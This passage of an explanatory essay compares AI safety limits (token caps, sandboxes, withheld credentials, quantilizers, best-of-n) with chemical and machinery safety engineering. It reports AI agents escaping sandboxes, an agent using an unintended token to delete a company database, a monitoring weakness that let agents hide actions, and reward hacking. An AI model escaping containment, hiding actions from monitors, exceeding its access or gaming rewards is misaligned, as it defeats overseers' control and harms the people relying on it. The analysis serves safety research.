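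Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Research on safety and security is exempt. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to investor pressure to release models quickly. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus for its share sale that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, according to techtrenches.dev.

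### How many of the reductions lasted?

The table lists the main reductions and what each company had in place afterwards. For reductions that had not ended, the last column gives the latest reported state.

| Developer | What it reduced | How long | Afterwards, or at last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal use of the long-horizon model | Not published | Limited access, with monitoring of whole sessions |
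| Anthropic | Changes to training environments | About a month | Repaired and re-certified environments |
| OpenAI | Research runs with code or internet-capable tools | Varied | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
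| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Ended by 31 August | Stronger isolation and live monitoring |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most training resumed, with live monitoring |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Offline training and improved monitoring |
| OpenAI | Use of the research model behind the Hugging Face incident | Since July | Deactivated and encrypted |
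| OpenAI | Access to Astra's strongest cyber functions | Since September | Testers first, with wider access planned |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Since September | Still held back on 18 November |
| OpenAI | Live internet access during frontier training | Since 1 October | Still in force on 18 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January at the earliest |
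| Anthropic | Use of new models to build more capable ones | 14 days per model | Announced on 30 November |

Eight of the 14 reductions had wholly or mostly ended. In seven of those, the work resumed with more monitoring than before. The eighth, Anthropic's April freeze, ended with repaired training environments instead. The developers did put other safeguards in place, unlike the Bhopal plant, which kept running with its refrigeration off. But the new safeguards rely heavily on monitoring, and Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

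Of the six remaining reductions, only offline training and the limits on Astra's cyber functions let the work continue in a restricted form. The other four stop or delay a whole activity. Neither company appears to have slowed its agents' actions or cut their inference budgets.

OpenAI has also made its session monitor interrupt less and planned for wider use of Astra's cyber functions. Users of coding agents similarly moved towards requiring fewer approvals. Some loosening is reasonable if the safeguards were too strict, but outsiders can't easily tell when it starts to weaken protection.

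### What the cases cannot show

Neither company kept a comparison group under the old rules, and both changed several things at once. The September incident could mean that OpenAI's August safeguards were inadequate, or that better monitoring caught an escape that would previously have gone unnoticed.

One experiment by Anthropic comes closer to a proper comparison. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This supports repairing training environments, as Anthropic did in April, but it doesn't measure how much those repairs helped, because the experiment used a much higher concentration of flawed environments than ordinary training would.

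Outsiders have checked only part of what the companies report. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

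The blogger at techtrenches.dev similarly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or can confirm when it begins. He still believes Anthropic delayed something, because it disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN.

Developers may also have imposed or lifted other restrictions without announcing them, so eight out of 14 can't be used to estimate how often such limits last across the industry. The follow-up is also short. When OpenAI last reported on offline training, the restriction had been in force for just under seven weeks.

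## Do these limits reduce the hazard at its source?

Most of the limits described so far are added controls, such as token caps, rate limits and approval steps, which someone can disable by changing a setting. Removing a system's access to a tool or password is closer to what chemical engineers call an inherent measure, but it prevents only the harms that depend on that access, and only in that system. Whether any outside limit is inherent depends on where an AI system's hazard lies.

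### In the weights or in the conditions of use?

On one view, the hazard is the capability stored in a model's weights, and every outside limit is an added control, like the lock on a shed that holds chlorine. Zheng and colleagues use similar language when they call an agent's technical abilities inherent and its autonomy a matter of authorisation. They compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to ask first. AISI's cyber tests also fit this view, because models with unchanged weights completed much longer tasks with a larger token budget.

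On the other view, a hazard can also lie in the conditions of use. Hendershot allows for this in his account of the chemical definition, and one of his examples is compressed air. Air at 500 pounds per square inch is the same air that people breathe, so the hazard comes entirely from the pressure, and releasing the pressure safely removes the hazard. Similarly, a model can't delete a database it isn't connected to.

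Dynamite is evidence against a strict version of the capability view. Hendershot lists it as an example of inherently safer design, even though its nitroglycerine keeps all its energy. So engineers accept a change that makes an accident less likely or less severe without relying on a device or a person, even if the dangerous property remains.

One weakness of the conditions view is that an agent can sometimes change the conditions it works in, whereas air can't raise its own pressure. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found an access token that nobody had meant it to use, and OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes. Some harm also needs no tools, since instructions for making a weapon are dangerous as soon as someone who would misuse them reads them.

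Much of this disagreement disappears once people say which hazard they mean. Hendershot argues that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Water-based latex paint, for instance, removes the fire hazard of solvent-based paint, but microorganisms can grow in it, so manufacturers add a biocide. Similarly, giving an AI agent no route to a company's database makes it inherently safer for that database, but doesn't protect a hospital from someone who attacks it with another copy of the same model.

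In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues that technical choices about a model can't make it safe on their own. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, he treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its users and the organisations around it. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to an accident under the worst conditions in its surroundings. At PocketOS, the hazardous state was that an agent could reach a powerful token for Railway, a hosting service that deleted data immediately. PocketOS could have changed that state by storing the token elsewhere, and Railway could have changed it by delaying the deletion.

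Dobbe gives the example of a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the highway. He suggests either redesigning the vision system to detect such lorries, or restricting its use to situations where its errors can't create a hazard. The restriction wouldn't make the software any less fallible, but its mistakes would do less harm. Dobbe also warns that developers rarely control all the conditions that lead to an accident, so somebody has to assign responsibility for the rest.

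*On the Safety of Machine Learning* uses "inherently safe design" in a different sense. The paper compares it to keeping hydrogen out of an airship instead of adding equipment to stop the hydrogen igniting. In machine learning, the equivalent of the hydrogen is a misleading pattern that a model has learned from its training data. People can find and remove such patterns if they can read the model's decision rule. Adding an explanation afterwards to an unreadable model doesn't count as inherently safe design, because the explanation isn't the rule the model uses.

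None of the four limits is inherent by this standard, because they all leave the decision rule unreadable. But the standard addresses hidden errors in what a model has learned, not the damage a capable model can do. An agent with a readable decision rule could still have permission to delete every file a company owns.

### Applying the four tests

The table applies the four tests from the chemical cases to five limits and to a model whose weights are public. The last column gives the closest category of safety measure.

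| Limit | Does it survive the failure of every control? | How easily can someone reverse it? | Does it shrink the total possible harm? | What hazard can it add? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's token cap | No, because software has to count and stop | By changing a setting | Only for long tasks, and only if it covers repeated attempts | The model may miss a hidden harmful aim | Active |
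| Trained-in reasoning length | Yes | By training the model further | Only for tasks that need long reasoning | The model may do more within a small budget | Inherent, for some tasks |
| Rate limit | No, because software has to hold actions back | By changing a setting | Only if someone stops the agent in time | Slower defence against attacks | Active |
| Approval step | No, because a person has to refuse | By switching to another mode | Only if people refuse harmful actions | Tired reviewers who approve too much | Procedural |
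| Missing tool or credential | Yes, if the agent has no other route | By granting the tool or credential | Yes, for harms that need it | Users may substitute a broader tool | Inherent, for those harms |
| Any outside limit on a model with public weights | No | By running a copy without it | No | False confidence in the limit | None, for people who run their own copy |

A limit on reasoning length that is trained into the model is the hardest to classify. The model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained under a token limit became worse at competition mathematics, even when it was later given a much larger token budget. Removing the limit would not restore the lost ability, so the loss is inherent. But the training hardly affected the model's science and programming scores. A developer who wanted to weaken a model at hacking would have to show that the training also made it worse at hacking.

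L1 was trained to keep its reasoning to roughly the length specified in its prompt. The training put the ability to follow a limit into the model's weights, but the limit itself is set in the prompt, so anyone who can edit the prompt can lengthen the reasoning.

Withholding a credential does well on the first test but less well on the second, because the deployer can restore it in minutes, much faster than a chemical plant could replace ammonia solution with pure ammonia. Even withholding a credential might not meet the definition in CEP, which requires a reduction so fundamental that nobody can defeat it without changing the process. It qualifies more easily if the test is whether the agent, rather than the deployer, can undo the change. That test is reasonable when the feared accident is a mistake by the agent, but not when the deployer may be careless or malicious.

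Of these limits, a sandbox is the closest to a passive safeguard. Like a strong reactor vessel, it contains a failure without having to detect it. A sandbox can still have flaws, and OpenAI's agents found several when the company asked them to look.

### A weak motor and a strong one held back

Makers of industrial machinery face a similar choice between removing power and controlling it. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe three steps in the machinery standard EN ISO 12100, in order of preference:

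1. Inherently safe design: avoid the hazard or limit it by design, for example with a less powerful engine that can't move a part fast enough to cause a severe collision.
2. Technical protection: add a mechanism, such as a light barrier that shuts the machine down when someone crosses it.
3. Information for users: warn people about the risk that remains, for example with a sign.

The difference between the first two steps is easiest to see when the protection fails. Suppose a robot arm starts from rest and moves for half a second before it hits someone. Ignoring gravity, it can't carry more energy than its motor has supplied, which is the motor's power multiplied by the time, or 25 joules for a 50-watt motor and 1,000 joules for a 2,000-watt motor. Software could also limit the stronger motor to 25 joules, but if the software failed, the arm could hit with 40 times that energy.

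A less capable model is like the weak motor, and a capable model under a token cap is like the strong one. The older models AISI tested gained little from larger token budgets, so removing a cap from one of them would have changed little. Removing a cap of 2.5 million tokens from one of the best models could lengthen its time horizon about sevenfold. Choosing the weaker model therefore does more to reduce the hazard at its source, although that model also does less useful work. Adler and Klaes describe the same trade-off in robots that work beside people, where limiting a gripper's speed and force makes the robot safer but less productive.

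Limiting a model's capability differs from limiting a motor's power because a motor injures people with energy it supplies, whereas an agent mostly does damage through the systems it controls. A 50-watt motor could still open the valve on a tank of chlorine, and a weak model could still issue the short command that deletes a database. Capability limits reduce harms that require skill, but reducing harms that require only access means restricting the systems the model can reach.

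Adler and Klaes also explain why engineers are drawn to more selective protection. A robot could slow down only when a person is near and work at full speed otherwise. This reduces performance less than a permanently weak motor does, but the robot then has to recognise people reliably in every situation it may meet. Similarly, a check that blocks only an AI agent's harmful actions preserves more useful work than removing a tool does, but the check has to identify the harm, whereas removing the tool requires no such judgement.

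AI checks are still far less reliable than engineers expect critical safety functions to be. At the strictest level of IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, a function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it has to act. Adler and Klaes estimate that machine-learning models misclassify between one in ten and one in a thousand items on common tasks. Claude Code's auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, about 1,100 times the failure rate that the strictest level allows. Few deployers would need that level for a coding agent, but the gap is a reason to prefer limits that don't depend on classification when the possible harm is very large.

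### When the weights are public

A developer can enforce outside limits on every copy of a model only while it controls the weights. Once it publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model with a larger token budget, no approval step and whatever tools they like, and the developer can't recall the copies. A hospital that withholds a password from its own agent still protects itself from that agent's mistakes, but this doesn't restrict the copies other people run.

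How much a token cap reduces the hazard depends partly on how far public models, which can be run without the cap, trail the best private ones. AISI's figures imply that cutting a leading model's budget from 50 million to 2.5 million tokens sets it back about 13 months on cyber tasks. If public models improve in the same way and trail by less than 13 months, an uncapped public model will be able to carry out longer attacks than the best private model can under the cap, and the cap would mainly restrict people who accept it.

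A developer who publishes a model's weights has to build any reduction in capability into them before release. The developer could publish a less capable model or try to train a dangerous skill out of it. Either reduction is less permanent than diluting ammonia, since people who have the weights can train the model further and may recover what the developer removed.

Keeping the weights private is itself a control that can fail, because someone may steal or leak them. Anthropic gave this risk as one reason for delaying its next model in November. A theft would defeat all the developer's outside limits at once, however well each of them worked.

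### Making the system choose less extreme actions

The limits described so far restrict a system from outside. An internal limit would change how the system chooses between actions, so that it doesn't always pursue the highest score. This matters because the score developers give a system rarely captures everything they want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) cites a program trained to play a boat-racing game. The program earned the most points by circling to hit the same bonus repeatedly, and never finished the race.

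Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, proposed a design for such cases in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. Taylor's quantilizer works as follows:

1. Start with a trusted distribution, which gives the probability of each action when a trusted source chooses. It might describe what people usually do in the same situation.
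2. Rank the actions by how well the system expects them to achieve its goal.
3. Keep the best fraction *q* of the distribution. If *q* is 0.01, this is the top 1%, counted by probability.
4. Choose at random from what remains, in proportion to the original probabilities.

If *q* is 1, the system imitates the trusted source. As *q* approaches zero, the system moves towards choosing the highest-scoring action that the source might ever take. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market. If it always maximised its profit, it might choose a strategy that crashes the market. People rarely trade that way, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour would rarely do so either.

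The guarantee follows from the third and fourth steps. Throwing away 99% of the distribution and rescaling the rest multiplies each remaining probability by 100. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

Here *D*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Now let *C*(*a*) be the harm that the action would do, including harm that nobody thought to put in the score. If *C*(*a*) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it and adding up over all actions gives:

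expected harm under *Q* = Σ *Q*(*a*) *C*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*) *C*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected harm under *D*

Suppose the trusted source causes a disaster once in a million decisions. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand. The risk is that high only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. If disastrous actions are spread evenly through the ranking, the risk stays at one in a million. A system that always takes the best-scoring action has no such bound, because it will cause a disaster every time a disastrous action scores highest.

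The proof for quantilizers doesn't use a description of the harm, so the designers don't have to foresee the harm and the system doesn't have to recognise it. In this respect a quantilizer is more like diluted ammonia, which is less dangerous if it leaks, than like an alarm, which has to detect the leak.

### What the guarantee assumes

The bound is weak unless harm is rare in the trusted distribution. If one in a hundred decisions drawn from that distribution causes harm, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could cause harm every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate the harm in them. It also describes *q* as risky to adjust, because lowering it seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

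Very rare harms are hard to rule out from records. To be 95% confident that the trusted source causes a disaster less than once in a million decisions, an observer would need about three million decisions without one. Carey's largest collection had 3,835 demonstrations. Even if all of them had been harmless, the observer could conclude only that the rate was below about one in 1,280. Dividing by *q* = 0.01 gives a bound of about 8%, far too high for a disaster.

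The proof also assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only make an action worse. If some ordinary actions do hidden harm and others bring hidden benefits, the average may look fine, but the quantilizer may keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. Carey shows that the guarantee still holds, but is weaker, if hidden benefits have a known upper limit. If they have no upper limit, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. If there is a limit on how bad the hidden part can be, but none on how good, either imitation or ordinary maximising gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

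Most agents take many steps, and the bound weakens with each one. If each decision carries a risk of up to one in ten thousand, the bound over 1,000 decisions is 10%, compared with 0.1% for the trusted source. After 10,000 decisions it reaches 100%, so it provides no guarantee. Even these bounds hold only if the source remains trustworthy in whatever situations the quantilizer creates, including ones that people seldom get into.

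The bound weakens much faster if the harm comes from a combination of steps. Each choice can make its step 100 times as likely, so three choices can make a particular sequence a million (100³) times as likely. A sequence that people would follow one time in a million could become certain. Stealing data often works this way, since finding a file, copying it and sending it can each be an ordinary action.

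A designer can avoid this by having the system choose among whole plans instead of single steps. The factor then stays at 100 however long the plan is. But the system can choose only plans that a person might have carried out from beginning to end, and it can improve on them only by selecting once from the top 1%. It would also need a trusted distribution over complete plans, which is harder to obtain than one over single actions.

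*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps by treating the unknown harm as a penalty added to the reward. It gives an algorithm whose running time grows manageably with the size of the task, and concludes that quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The algorithm solves the computational problem, but people still have to supply a source whose harm is low.

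Another dispute concerns what a quantilizer would build. An agent told only to do well enough might create a second agent that maximises. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if the trusted distribution makes such delegation very unlikely. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. The two positions are compatible, because the bound limits how often a quantilizer delegates to a maximiser but not what the maximiser does afterwards. The bound would also be weak for an agent that does AI research, since researchers routinely build optimising systems.

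### A quantilizer in three games

Carey built quantilizers for three simple games and gave each one a score that only roughly matched the real aim. In the first, a car had to climb out of a valley, but the score rewarded it for being further to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating.

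Carey collected human demonstrations of each game and trained neural networks to imitate those that ranked highest on the flawed score. For comparison, he trained other systems to imitate all the demonstrations or to maximise the score directly.

The maximisers gamed the score in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than the maximisers on the real aim. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly outperformed plain imitation in the hopping game, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

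A shortage of data may explain part of this, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is only about four games. Carey also points out that a network only approximates the behaviour it imitates, while the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer.

Training built the limit into the weights of these quantilizers. Carey applied *q* when he selected the training data, so the finished networks had no setting for it, and making them more aggressive would have required retraining them. For large language models, building in the limit through training remains mostly an idea. A reply to a comment on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

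### Best-of-*n* and optimisation pressure

Best-of-*n* selection, a method already used with language models, resembles quantilizing. The model writes *n* answers to the same question, a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer scores them, and software returns the highest-scoring one. Raising *n* increases the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the selection favours high scores.

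Best-of-*n* has the same kind of bound as a quantilizer. An answer that the model gives once in a million attempts has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing among 100 independent candidates, and the software can choose only from those candidates. So *n* = 100 gives the same bound as *q* = 0.01, with the model's ordinary behaviour as the trusted distribution. The bound is useful only if that behaviour is already safe.

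Researchers often measure optimisation pressure by how far selection or training moves a model's behaviour from where it started. Their usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of the answers haven't changed and grows as they move apart. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give its value for best-of-*n*:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

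With natural logarithms, this is about 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. The pressure rises slowly because each extra answer adds less than the one before.

To see what the pressure does, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model as the true judge of quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then selected answers with the smaller ones. As *n* grew, the true score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that this formula fitted best-of-*n*:

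true score gained = *d* × (*α* − *β* *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest when *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*, where *d* is twice as large as at the peak and the KL divergence is four times as large. The formula, fitted to results for up to 1,000 answers, also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The best *n* can be small. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 result by Dubois and colleagues in which answers got worse once *n* exceeded 16. A quarter of the preference labels in that work were wrong, which is about how often real annotators disagree. If Gao's formula applied there, the whole gain would disappear by about *n* = 4,200.

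Experiments on optimizing AI systems against a reward model are the closest AI research has come to measuring how much optimization is best. With too little, a system doesn't get the full benefit of the reward model, and with too much, it exploits the reward model's mistakes. However, the experiments measure the quality of answers, and a low-quality answer is not necessarily dangerous.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the system's competence. They conclude that people can avoid catastrophe from such a system only by constraining its capabilities, and that the right amount of constraint also produces valuable results.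 This is the strongest theoretical case for attenuation, but it applies only where the goal stays fixed and the conditions hold.

### Finding the right amount of pressure

A deployer needs to know where the peak is before passing it. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under common assumptions, the true score of best-of-*n* changes direction at most once as *n* grows. This makes the best *n* easy to search for, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it using examples with both the reward model's score and the true score. This requires knowing the true quality of some answers, which is difficult if the feared harm is of a kind nobody has thought of.

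They also test a milder form of selection, which favours high-scoring answers but does not always choose the highest. Like a quantilizer, it chooses partly at random, so it relies less on a single extreme score that may be a mistake.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much pressure a reward model can bear from the amount of data behind it. If *M* is the number of human comparisons used in training and *K* the allowed KL divergence, the possible gain grows roughly with:

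√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, the data provide no further guidance, and more optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Adding data raises this limit slowly. In a simplified model, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by about 38% if all the answers compared are relevant to the question, and by about 52% if a tenth of them are.

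They tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a reward model with 70 billion weights as the true judge and models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights to imitate it. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. As in Gao's experiments, the judge was itself a model, so the test measures how well small models can imitate a large one, which may be easier than imitating human judges.

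### When limiting the pressure fails

A limit on KL divergence constrains an average, so it can still allow rare extremes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how this can make the limit ineffective if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

Suppose that once in a trillion attempts, the original model gives an answer that is mistakenly scored at one million. Training makes this answer ten million times as likely, or once in 100,000 attempts, and leaves the model's behavior otherwise unchanged. The average score rises by ten, but the true quality of the answers hardly changes. The KL divergence, the measure of pressure, is only about 0.00015, roughly 1/12,000 of the value for best-of-16.

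A quantilizer would not allow that change, because it limits how much more likely any single answer can become. With *q* = 0.01, the mistaken answer could appear at most once in ten billion attempts. But heavy-tailed errors can also make a quantilizer useless. Kwa and colleagues analyse an agent that chooses at random among actions above a threshold score, as a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, more of the actions above it score highly because of error rather than because they are good, until the agent does no better on average than the distribution it started from. The bound on harm still holds for any given *q*, but the agent no longer provides the benefit that was supposed to justify the extra risk.

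Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences of text that would get an undeservedly high score from one of the models. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They caution that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy tails are common elsewhere.

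KL divergence also can't be used to compare different kinds of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same improvement. They warn that a small but well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour while staying within a tight KL limit. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be unsafe for another.

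The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that developers need to both limit optimization pressure and improve the reward signal, because reducing pressure doesn't repair an unreliable signal and even a better signal fails under unlimited pressure. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) offers one way to improve the signal during best-of-*n* selection. The method lowers the scores of answers the system is uncertain about, so that an unfamiliar answer can't be selected merely because the reward model misjudged it.

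Whoever runs a model can raise *n* or remove such a penalty, just as they can change a token cap. Limits on training, however, leave their effect in the weights. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that when a model learns to exploit its reward, its weights change direction much more than in a clean run. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, restricting each update to the directions seen in clean training delayed the exploitation and preserved more of the model's performance. A delay is useful if someone checks the model and stops training in time, much as cold storage at Bhopal would have given the operators longer to respond.
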